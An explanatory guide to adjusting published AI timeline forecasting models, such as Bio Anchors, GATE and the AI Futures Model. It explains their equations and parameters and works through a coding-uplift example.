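# Adjusting and Testing Published AI Timeline Models

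## What an AI timeline model contains

An AI timeline model is a set of equations that turns assumptions about AI progress into a date, or a distribution of dates, for a defined milestone. The milestone may be an AI that can do all the programming at a leading AI company, or one that can also do the company's research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) surveys earlier methods, going back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 compared the growth of computing power with the number of operations a human brain performs each second and predicted human-level AI by 2010. Recent models have many more parts, and several authors have put theirs online with adjustable inputs. For example, a reader who expects computing power to grow more slowly than the author does can enter a lower growth rate and see how the date changes.

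### Distance, speed and date

Most of these models share a simple core. Capability grows at some rate, the milestone requires some level of capability, and the date is the moment when growth reaches that level. If growth is steadily exponential, the calculation needs only three numbers:

$$\text{time to milestone} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{level required}}{\text{level today}}\right)$$

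The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. As an invented example, suppose today's best AI can complete programming tasks that take a person 8 hours, and a forecaster thinks full automation of programming requires completing tasks that take 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time work. The required level is 128 times today's, which is seven doublings. The milestone arrives in 28 months if each doubling takes four months, or in 49 months if each takes seven.

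Errors in the three numbers affect the forecast by different amounts. Setting the requirement eight times too low leaves out three doublings, which makes the forecast one year too early at the faster pace. A wrong doubling time makes every doubling too long or too short, so it shifts the forecast more when the milestone is further away.

The level required is usually the hardest of the three to justify, and forecasters call their evidence for it an anchor. Older models use estimates of the computation in a human brain. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, began instead with the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Its model starts from the same calculation as the toy example, then accounts for three possibilities that a straight extrapolation leaves out. The supply of chips, money and staff may grow more slowly, AI may speed up AI research,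 and later doublings may come more easily than earlier ones.

### Measures of capability

Most of these models project the growth of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since a reference date. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Software efficiency rises when researchers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an online forecasting tool from a research institute that studies AI trends, uses investment and hardware prices to calculate the "physical" operations available in a given year, then adjusts for better algorithms to get "effective" operations. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note that Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026, uses typical growth rates of 2.6-fold a year for compute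 and 5-fold a year for software efficiency. Together they make effective compute grow 13-fold a year, doubling roughly every three months.

Nobody can observe effective compute directly. To say that a new method reaches the same capability with a fifth of the operations, one must already be able to tell when two AI models are equally capable. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this, and adds that it is increasingly doubtful whether a single figure for training compute can determine capability at all. Its website has therefore shown the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by default since August 2026. Epoch AI computes the index from results on many benchmarks. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each AI model, so that models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. The size of a point is set by convention, and only differences between scores are meaningful.

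In the AI Futures Project's model, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points. The project sets this relationship using two values from August 2026, a frontier score of 161 and growth of 15 points a year. A gap in ECI points can therefore be converted into a number of doublings of effective compute.

Time horizon is a more concrete measure. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, keeps a suite of about 230 tasks that take people anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. For some tasks METR has timed people at work, and for the rest a researcher has estimated the time. Each AI typically attempts each task eight times, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results:

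$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ the human time for the task, $\sigma$ the S-shaped logistic function and $\beta$ the steepness of the curve. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. This is a quarter of the 50% horizon when $\beta$ is 1, and less when the curve is shallower. A forecaster who switches from one horizon to the other must also restate the requirement.

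The suite contains few long tasks and none above 30 hours, so the newest results are imprecise, with confidence intervals that often span a factor of two in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, METR found a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on all tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones alone. The kind of task affects the horizon even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check at around 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, and the horizon on randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies at a half or a third of the METR figure. A factor of 20 is more than four doublings, which shifts the toy forecast by about 17 months unless the forecaster also restates the requirement for the same kind of task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report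 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers' work, avoids the question of what task length means. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made it their favourite anchor in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a revision of the AI Futures Project's forecasts. They are more confident about what speedup corresponds to full automation of coding than about what task length does.

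Uplift is hard to measure reliably. An experiment by METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4, up from 1.25 in a survey seven months earlier. The gain, meaning uplift minus 1, therefore rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, which is one doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to about three and a half months, because the later survey concerned a model that was above Anthropic's long-run trend. The two surveys are also not directly comparable, because the earlier figure is a median among heavy users and the later one is a geometric mean. Staff may well exaggerate the gain. If they always do so by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected, but if they exaggerate more as they become more enthusiastic,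 it will be wrong.

### What a user can change

A parameter is a number in the model that a user can change, such as the doubling time of the time horizon. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project ran the group's model with a steady exponential trend in time horizon. The result was 2034 for the Automated Coder, the milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. When Kokotajlo changed the doubling time to about four months, based on more recent AI models, and kept the other parameters the same, the date moved to 2030.

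An input series is a projection over time that the user enters into the model, such as the compute or staff of a leading AI company. Kwa, for example, assumes that human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. When the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* model, it also projected slower growth in a leading company's compute and staff. The slower growth alone moved its forecast date for the "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, about one year later.

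A model's structure is its equations and causal links, which stay fixed while a user changes the parameters. The *AI 2027* model treated research labour as the only input to software progress. Its successor also counts the compute that researchers need for experiments, and this change also moved the forecast about a year later. The older model mistakenly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, the growth of software efficiency would double for ever, as though improvements never got harder to find. The AI Futures Project had not noticed this assumption, and a user could have tried every setting without finding it. The group reports that such changes to the modelling moved its views more than new evidence did.

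The definition of the milestone can matter more than anything else. A 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, gave a median of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Kwa forecasts 99% automation of AI research, rather than 100%, because automation in his equations approaches 100% but never reaches it. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on forecasts from November 2026, complains that people who compare timelines often mean different events. Some mean the existence of a system, and others mean the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

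A forecast's definition may also include a condition. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project decided that its dates would apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, its members had been unclear on whether the dates allowed for governments slowing development, and did not all agree.

### The research feedback loop

Most of these models contain a loop. AI does part of the work of AI research, the research goes faster, and faster research produces better AI. Against this works a drag. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain in software efficiency takes more research than the last. Kwa writes both forces in two equations:

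$$S' = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

$$f = \sigma\big(v(\log(CS) - \log E)\big)$$

$S$ is software efficiency and $S'$ is the speed at which it rises. $L$ is human labour, $C$ is compute, and $f$ is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. The product $CS$ is effective compute, $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and $v$ sets how much automation increases as effective compute grows. The larger the exponent $\beta$ (unrelated to METR's steepness), the more research a further percentage gain in $S$ requires.

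Automation feeds back into research speed through the term $L/(1-f)$. As AI takes over some tasks, people move to the remaining ones. With half the tasks automated, each remaining task gets twice the human labour, and with 90% automated it gets ten times as much. Research as a whole speeds up by much less, because experiments also need compute and extra labour brings diminishing returns. The exponent $\alpha$ represents this, and the ranges in METR's note put it between about 0.1 and 0.35. At 0.25, ten times the labour makes software progress only 1.8 times as fast.

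This gap between staff productivity and the speed of progress appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the one detailed outside study of an AI company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In Kwa's equation, multiplying labour by 12 makes progress 1.3 to 2.4 times as fast, depending on $\alpha$. The measured 1.9 falls within that range, but the range is wide enough that many other results would too. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic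 redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the part of the acceleration in progress due to AI is 1.7-fold. They warn that making progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. A user who enters a survey figure for productivity in a field meant for the overall pace of progress will get a date that is far too early.

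Some models include the wider economy in the feedback loop. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, links the automation of labour to output, consumption and investment, and part of that investment funds further AI development. Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model leave the wider economy out.

Because of the loop, equal changes in an assumption do not move the date by equal amounts. More automation has little effect while AI does little of the research. Raising $f$ from 10% to 20% gives each remaining task one eighth more labour, whereas raising it from 80% to 90% doubles the labour per task. An assumption that brings automation forward therefore also speeds up later research. One that delays automation keeps research near human speed for longer, while improvements keep getting harder to find. Input series can widen this difference. In Kwa's projections, staff and compute grow fast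 before 2029 and more slowly afterwards, so a path that has not reached high automation by then must rely on slower-growing inputs.

The toy forecast can show the effect with the first doubling kept at four months. Each later doubling could take 20% less time than the one before it if the loop outweighs the drag, or 20% more if the drag outweighs the loop.

| Length of each doubling, against the one before | Milestone 7 doublings away | Milestone 14 doublings away |
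|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 16 months | 19 months |
| The same | 28 months | 56 months |
| 20% longer | 52 months | 237 months |

If each doubling is 20% shorter than the last, the nearer milestone arrives 12 months earlier and the more distant one about three years earlier. If doublings lengthen instead, the milestones arrive 24 months and fifteen years later, respectively. With the shrinking doublings, any number of them takes at most 20 months in total, so the level required for the milestone has little effect on the forecast date, whereas it has a very large effect when doublings lengthen.

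Both rows are plausible. The AI Futures Project estimates a ratio of this kind for the period after AI has taken over AI research, when only the AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments improves. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of research speed takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the December 2025 model, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, but doublings still get shorter in 38% of the simulations.

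### Why authors publish the controls

The AI Futures Project prefers publishing a model to just announcing a date because its view rests on many considerations, and equations let readers see how it has weighed them. Its members also say that building models has shown them which arguments deserve the most attention, and that a model makes it easier to take in new data. They do not think they can defer to experts, who disagree with one another and mostly seem not to have thought hard about the question.

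The modelers do not want anyone to trust this model, or any other, completely. Only some of the parameter values are based on empirical data, and "the rest are intuitive guesses", which readers who disagree can change. Kokotajlo says that he does not trust the model all that much on timelines, but uses it because he trusts no other single method more.

Kwa spent about 15 hours on his note and puts little weight on its exact dates. He describes the assumptions behind his parameters as "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". Modelers thus reuse each other's guesses, so two models that agree on a date may share a guess as well as evidence.

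## Choosing a model and finding its controls

Between 2020 and 2025, forecasters published six timeline models that readers can alter in some form. The three from 2020 to 2023 are now mostly of historical interest because their input data are old, but later modelers kept much of their structure.

### The models of 2020 to 2023

Bio Anchors, the earliest of the six, forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, first estimates how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020:

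$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the AI performs per "subjective second", the time in which it does about as much thinking as a person does in a second. $H$, the effective horizon, is the number of subjective seconds of experience that yield one useful piece of feedback for training. Training a neural network with $P$ weights takes $KP^{\alpha}$ such pieces of feedback.

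Cotra centres $F$ on about $10^{16}$, ten times the estimate for the human brain, and $P$ on about $3 \times 10^{14}$. $H$ is the most uncertain, and Cotra considers anything from one second to several years plausible. Raising $H$ from one second to one year multiplies the requirement by more than 30 million, or about 25 doublings.

Three of Cotra's six hypotheses apply the formula to networks like those of 2020, with short, medium or long horizons. The other three use evolution, the human genome and a human lifetime as anchors. A user gives each hypothesis a probability in a Python notebook (a document with runnable code), then uses a spreadsheet to estimate when developers could afford the computation. Cotra supplies best-guess, conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast. The report's median was 2050. The model does not include AI speeding up AI research, and it has no setting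 for adding this effect.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) forecasts the same milestone but bases its estimate on a test of writing instead of the brain. It estimates how much training an AI needs before a human judge must read a very long sample to tell its work from an expert's. Epoch AI puts the necessary length at 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (word fragments); a typical scientific paper is about 5,600. A "slowdown factor" accounts for human judges needing more text than an ideal statistical judge. A scaling law, an equation relating an AI's prediction errors to its size and training data, then converts the length into the computation needed for training. The forecast date is the year when effective compute, projected from investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, exceeds that requirement.

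The web page once had controls for all this, but Epoch AI disabled them on 5 March 2024 to make the page compatible with its new website. It now offers the code instead. According to the code's instructions (*timelines-direct-approach*), one script draws the graphs and prints a summary.

Anyone using the code should check the default values before changing them. The sample output in the instructions gives transformative AI a 29% chance of arriving by 2030, whereas the web page gives 57%. The page also mixes old and new values. Its appendix centres the growth of training budgets on 63% a year, a guess that Epoch AI replaced in October 2023, and uses a rate of algorithmic progress that Epoch AI had replaced in July. Old defaults may well explain the lower figure in the sample output.

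*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports the results of running the model with input values from a forecasting tournament that closed in October 2022. Most of the difference from Epoch AI's results came from two inputs, the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and spending. Even with the tournament forecasters' inputs, the model gave much earlier dates than the forecasters gave when asked directly. Presumably they had reasons to expect a later date that none of the model's inputs represent.

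Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) added the research feedback loop and the wider economy. Its milestone is AI that could readily automate all cognitive labour, and it defines "takeoff" as the time between the point when AI could automate 20% of cognitive labour and that milestone. It estimates dates for both. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each calculates output from capital, labour, effective compute and the current level of automation, and that output determines the capital, compute and automation in the next time step. All three are constant elasticity of substitution (CES) functions, in which one number sets how easily one input can replace another.

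Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a web playground where users can enter values, along with several ready-made analyses, including a summary of 10,000 random samples. Users can also run the code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, which reads its values from a spreadsheet that they copy and edit. The spreadsheet gives each parameter a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value, which serve as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles in random runs. A separate sheet sets the correlations between parameters.

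One command ranks the parameters by how much each changes the length of the takeoff. A parameter that moves the arrival date by a decade could therefore rank low if it moves both milestones together. Epoch AI labels the code as work in progress and advises against reading it, so the playground is a better starting point for most people.

### GATE and the *AI 2027* model

GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, models the automation of all labour tasks. The user can set how much computation full automation requires. The "FLOP gap" sets how gradually automation proceeds before that point, and a smaller gap makes it more sudden. Other parameters cover the returns to research on hardware and software, the limits on their efficiency, the cost of expanding the stock of chips quickly, and how well automated tasks can substitute for the ones people still do.

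*GATE* calculates investment instead of taking it as an input. An imaginary planner chooses saving and AI spending to maximize the present value of everything people will consume. A reader who expects investors to lose patience in 2028 therefore can't enter lower spending for that year, and has to make investment less attractive instead, for example by raising the rate at which the planner discounts the future. In the basic version, the planner has perfect foresight, so it invests knowing what AI will eventually do. An optional add-on makes the planner uncertain and lets it learn from events. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to moderate both investment and automation.

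The playground's documentation lists two more add-ons, one for whether displaced workers find other tasks and one for the benefits of research that investors do not capture. Epoch AI does not present the results as its own forecasts, and considers the model more useful for the general pattern of automation than for exact numbers. It also warns that the program sometimes fails to find the planner's best choice, which makes results unreliable for some parameter values. The documentation suggests checking surprising results by changing the settings slightly and seeing whether the output changes a lot. If it does, the jump may be an error in the calculation rather than a real effect of the assumption.

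The *AI 2027* timelines model of April 2025 has no web controls. *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, by Jurkovic and Lifland, provides code that reads its parameters from a text file. One program extrapolates time horizon, and another starts from benchmark results and adds time for the gaps between doing well on a benchmark and doing the real job. A separate folder holds a version from May 2025.

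All durations in these timeline simulations are in working time, with 40 hours to a week and 2,000 hours to a year, so a month is about 167 hours. A user who instead enters 720, the hours in a calendar month, makes the task more than four times too long and adds about two doublings to the forecast.

The table sets these models beside the AI Futures Model, which replaced the *AI 2027* model in December 2025.

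| Model | Milestone | From inputs to date | Parameters | Form and state | What the user cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors (2020) | Transformative AI | Computation required for training, against what developers can afford | Five in the training formula, plus probabilities for six hypotheses | Notebook and spreadsheets | AI has no effect on the speed of research |
| Direct Approach (2023) | Transformative AI | Investment, hardware and algorithms extrapolated until they meet a requirement based on imitating expert writing | 11, counting the scaling law as one | Code only; web controls off since March 2024 | AI has no effect on research or the economy |
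| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | AI able to automate all cognitive labour | Investment buys compute and research; automation raises output, which funds more of both | Three values for each, from conservative to aggressive | Web playground; code with a spreadsheet | The form of the three production functions |
| GATE (2025) | Automation of all labour tasks | A planner invests in AI; automation raises output and further investment | Three categories, plus three add-ons | Web playground | Firms do not compete, and data never run short |
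| *AI 2027* model (April 2025) | Superhuman coder | Time horizon or benchmark results extrapolated, with AI speeding up research | One settings file for timelines, another for takeoff | Code only | Research does not depend on compute for experiments |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025, changed August 2026) | Automated Coder, then later milestones up to superintelligence | Effective compute automates coding, which speeds up software research and raises effective compute | 33 in METR's count of February 2026 | Interactive website | Data have no separate role, and AI does not speed up chip research or production |

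The AI Futures Model is the only one of the six whose authors have revised it in 2026. In September 2026, the AI Futures Project still directed visitors to the model's interactive version.

### Inside the AI Futures Model

The model starts with two input series, the leading AI company's human staff and its compute. It divides the compute in fixed proportions among training new AI models, running experiments and running AI coders.

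Effective compute, the product of training compute and software efficiency, determines the fraction of coding tasks that AI can do. The fraction follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105% by default, so it passes 100% at a finite amount of effective compute. From then on, no coding task requires a person. METR considers the 105% somewhat arbitrary. With the same midpoint and steepness, a ceiling of 101% would mean that getting from the midpoint to full automation takes about 1.5 times as many doublings of effective compute, though the model's calibration to present-day data could offset part of that increase.

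Three quantities determine the position and shape of this curve: today's coding uplift, the spread of difficulty among coding tasks, and the effective compute at which AI meets the definition of the Automated Coder. The user can choose the anchor for this effective compute level from a menu. If the anchor is time horizon or revenue, the level comes from an extrapolated trend. If the anchor is uplift, the user enters how fast uplift is growing, and the model calculates the level.

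The next step combines human and AI labour. People work on any task, AI only on those it can do, and the model allocates both so as to get the most coding done. If $G_i$ is the total labour on task $i$, and there are $N$ equally important tasks, the combined coding labour is

$$L = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i^{-2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

The exponent of −2 means that plenty of labour on one task makes up only slightly for a shortage on another. Suppose that AI takes over half of the tasks and gives each of them ten times its previous labour. The people who did those tasks move to the other half, where each task now gets twice the labour. The formula gives 2.8 times the original coding labour. If extra labour on one task could not make up for a shortage on another at all, as METR's smaller model assumes, the result would be 2 times the original.

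The model takes roughly the square root of the combined figure to represent diminishing returns to extra labour, so 2.8 times the labour counts as coders working about 1.7 times as fast. It combines this speed with the compute available for experiments, in a formula where neither can fully replace the other. It then multiplies the result by research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Taste comes mainly from human researchers at first, but AI replaces them as its taste surpasses theirs.

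The product is research effort, which determines how fast software efficiency rises, with the same drag as in Kwa's equation. Higher software efficiency raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats at each time step.

In the August 2026 version, the AI Futures Project also simulates the training run of the leading AI. Better algorithms help only after the company has trained a new AI model with them, and the December version left out this delay. The change somewhat slows progress after full automation. It also lets the project estimate the effect of policies that limit the compute available for AI development.

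### Sliders, switches and presets

The website's five main sliders control the parameters that most affect the results, both before and after the Automated Coder arrives. When time horizon is the anchor, the arrival date depends most on the present doubling time, the horizon that the Automated Coder requires, and how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Setting this last parameter to 1 gives a steady exponential trend, and according to METR, changing it can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how fast research taste improves as effective compute grows.

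The advanced parameters section has checkboxes that disable particular features, so a user can see what a feature contributes before studying its parameters. If switching a feature off barely changes the date, its parameters need little attention, though they may matter under very different settings.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each have their own set of parameter values, and any of the three is a convenient starting point. Their values are close for some parameters, such as the ratio between the value that the best and the median researchers get from an experiment, which Lifland and Kokotajlo both set at 4 and Halstead at 4.35. They differ more on how fast AI's research taste improves, where Lifland uses 2.3, Halstead 2.69 and Kokotajlo 3. Lifland used 2.1 until a forthcoming evaluation by the group P-Zero Research suggested faster improvement.

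Mixing values from different sets is risky because the parameters depend on one another. For instance, Kokotajlo notes that replacing an accelerating time-horizon trend with a steady exponential one changes what a horizon of a given length means. The horizon required for the Automated Coder may then need to change too. Combining one forecaster's trend with another's requirement may produce a set of assumptions that neither forecaster would defend.

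The presets also do not reproduce the forecasters' final opinions. In December 2025, the model with Lifland's values gave a median of late 2030, but Lifland's own forecast was mid-2032 because he had allowed for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. Moving a slider changes only the model's output, so users who want their own forecast have to decide on such adjustments separately.

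It also helps to record the model version with each saved result, because identical settings can give different dates before and after a correction by the AI Futures Project. Until August 2026, the code calculated present-day progress as if people alone were producing it. This made effective compute appear to grow more slowly than it did, so each gain in time horizon seemed to need less of it. The model then included AI's help in its projections and predicted the Automated Coder too early.

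### Matching the milestone to the question

The Automated Coder milestone suits a user who wants to know when AI companies will stop needing programmers. For office work in general, the AI Futures Model has a broader milestone called TED-AI ("top-human-expert-dominating AI"), which could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources. The AI Futures Project says its model calculates such general abilities only very roughly from skill at AI research. The Full Takeoff Model deals with cognitive labour directly but uses older data. GATE is the natural choice for questions about economic growth or a tax on AI hardware, although it does not calculate wages, prices or interest rates.

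Dates from different models are hard to compare unless they refer to the same milestone. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE gives 2034 for artificial general intelligence with its median parameters, while the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model gives December 2031 for the superhuman coder. GATE's date is two or three years later, but it covers all kinds of work, while the other covers programming at one company. In simulations with Lifland's values, only 43% of runs went from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than three years. General ability at the level of human experts would come somewhere between those two milestones, so GATE could give an earlier date for it than the AI Futures Model does.

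Milestones with similar names can also have different definitions. To count as a superhuman coder, an AI must match a company with 30 copies of each programmer, all as good as the company's best one and working 30 times as fast. An Automated Coder only has to match the company's human programmers working without AI, and it may use 5% of the company's compute to do so. The AI Futures Project compared its old and new forecasts for the superhuman coder, which moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Comparing the old forecast for the superhuman coder with the new one for the Automated Coder would have understated the change.

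A model sometimes estimates the time between two milestones, which lets a reader convert a date for one into a date for the other. The Full Takeoff Model gives a median of 2045 for automating all cognitive labour and a median of 3.6 years for the takeoff from 20% automation to full automation. This puts 20% automation at about 2041, although subtracting one median from another is only approximate. The AI Futures Project quotes 2040 for full automation in the same model with Davidson's settings. That date may come from a single run with best-guess values, while 2045 comes from many runs with random values.

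The probabilities may also need converting. Until January 2024, Epoch AI scaled the Direct Approach's results as if transformative AI were certain to arrive this century. The published page now gives unscaled results, with a 91% chance by 2100. On the old scale, the median would be the year by which 45.5% of all runs had succeeded, which is earlier than the unscaled median, the year by which 50% had.

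### Old data, weak guesses and too much detail

A good set of equations can give a bad forecast if its inputs are outdated. When the AI Futures Project compared earlier forecasts, it found that compute and algorithms had both advanced faster than projected in the Full Takeoff Model. Updating the inputs without changing the equations moves that model's date from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. This shift is the best reason not to quote older models' original dates as current forecasts.

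The Direct Approach needs similar updates. It assumes that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million, takes its rate of algorithmic progress from research on computer vision, and adjusts its requirement to reflect that AI trained with about $10^{25}$ operations had not transformed the economy. Updating only the budget leaves the other two inputs as they were in 2023. Even the newest model was partly out of date by August 2026, when Halstead wrote that its input series dated from the previous December and that he now expected more spending on AI infrastructure.

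Users should also look for a model whose main parameters they can estimate from what they know. For the Direct Approach's slowdown factor, Epoch AI uses a median of 53, with a 70% range from about 10 to 290, and acknowledges that it has no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can tell human writing from an AI's. In Bio Anchors, the effective horizon is just as hard to observe. *GATE* has little evidence for its settings for research returns, automation and the substitution between tasks. A software manager could probably judge coding uplift better than any of these parameters, and an economist might know more about the cost of expanding chip production quickly. Where nobody has good evidence, changing a parameter still shows how much the forecast depends on it, but does little to narrow the forecast.

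A more detailed model can answer more questions. The AI Futures Model treats coding and research taste separately, so it can follow progress beyond the automation of coding, which METR's eight-parameter model cannot do. But Kwa, who wrote the smaller model, argues that complex models may be more sensitive to modeling assumptions, fit past data too closely and be harder to understand. He found that the AI Futures Model's conclusions were fairly robust to simplification.

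Models differ in how they combine labour and compute in research. The AI Futures Project chose a formula in which unlimited compute cannot produce unlimited progress without more labour. Kwa used a simpler one in which it can. He expects the choice to matter little because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period in question, though he notes that it affects the fastest runs most. A user estimating the date of automation can reasonably leave this setting alone and focus on the capability trend, but the setting is worth re-examining for estimates of how quickly superintelligence might follow.

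## Entering your own values: a worked example

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published a three-parameter model simple enough to work through on a calculator. It uses coding uplift alone to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. The Project considers it the best simple model for forecasting that date and says it gives similar results to the full AI Futures Model. METR also favours uplift in its research note, because even rough estimates of it may narrow the range of dates more than time horizon does.

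### Deriving the formula

The model assumes that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Let $U_{\text{now}}$ be today's uplift, $U_{\text{AC}}$ the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, and $D$ the number of months in which the gain doubles. After $t$ months, the gain is

$$U(t) - 1 = (U_{\text{now}} - 1) \times 2^{t/D}$$

Setting $U(t)$ equal to $U_{\text{AC}}$ and solving for $t$ gives

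$$\text{months to AC} = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{U_{\text{AC}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median values are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and 21 months from August 2026 is May 2028. Each of the other rows in the table changes one of these values and keeps the other two.

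| Values | Calculation | Months to AC |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 5 × log₂(19 / 1) | 21 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 3.5 × log₂(19 / 1) | 15 |
| Uplift today of 1.2 | 5 × log₂(19 / 0.2) | 33 |
| Uplift today of 4 | 5 × log₂(19 / 3) | 13 |
| Uplift of 32 for the Automated Coder | 5 × log₂(31 / 1) | 25 |

Because the trend is exponential, the wait is proportional to the doubling time but only logarithmic in the threshold. Cutting the doubling time by 30%, from 5 months to 3.5, cuts the wait by 30%, while doubling the required gain adds only five months. A user who thinks the Automated Coder requires an uplift of 100, five times Kokotajlo's figure, gets a wait of 33 months, only about a year longer than his.

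Today's uplift is also inside the logarithm, but the formula first subtracts 1 from it, so small differences matter a great deal when uplift is low. An uplift of 1.2 is only 15% higher than one of 1.04, but the gain is five times as large, and the wait is 33 months instead of 44. With an uplift of exactly 1, the formula gives no date, because a gain of zero never grows. If you forget to subtract 1, Kokotajlo's forecast shortens to 17 months, and the forecast for an uplift of 1.2 drops from 33 months to 20.

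### Evidence for today's uplift

Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. It comes from an experiment that METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers. They listed more than 800 tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided for each whether they could use AI. With AI, the 47 newly recruited developers took 4% less time per task, and the ten who had taken part in an earlier experiment took 18% less. Dividing the time without AI by the time with AI gives uplifts of 1.04 and 1.22. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% increase in time, so neither result rules out AI having no effect or slowing developers down.

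METR believes these figures are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a 20% speedup under assumptions that favor high values, but no reweighting can recover the tasks that developers never submitted. The results also cover only the tools of late 2025 and people who work outside AI companies.

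The highest figure Kokotajlo considers is 4, from Anthropic's April 2026 survey, in which technical staff compared working with Claude Mythos Preview to working with no AI. Their answers varied widely. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt complains that almost nothing about the survey is public, including what the company means by productivity. He thinks well-informed employees would put the speedup closer to 1.5. His own low-confidence guesses are 1.55 for the staff's work overall and 1.75 for research engineering.

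Kokotajlo also had a private estimate from Greenblatt of 1.7 for research labour as a whole, and assumed that the figure for coding alone would be higher. He chose 2 by judging how much to trust each of these sources, and no measurement gives it directly. With his other values, the figures he was weighing give anything from 13 to 44 months.

### Evidence for the doubling time

The starting figure of 1.25 comes from a very small survey. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, seven researchers spent over two hours testing the model on their own work, and six estimated how much it raised their productivity: 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%. The median is 25%. A rise from 1.25 to the April 2026 figure of 4 means the gain grew from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, which is 3.6 doublings at about two months each. With Kokotajlo's other values, a two-month doubling time puts the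 Automated Coder eight months away.

Comparing one survey's median with another's geometric mean makes little difference to the doubling time. Using the geometric mean of the six earlier answers, 1.35, lengthens it only to 2.3 months. The choice of the first survey matters more. A forum user, wunan, quotes a median of 2 among heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. If we start from that figure, the gain took about three months to double.

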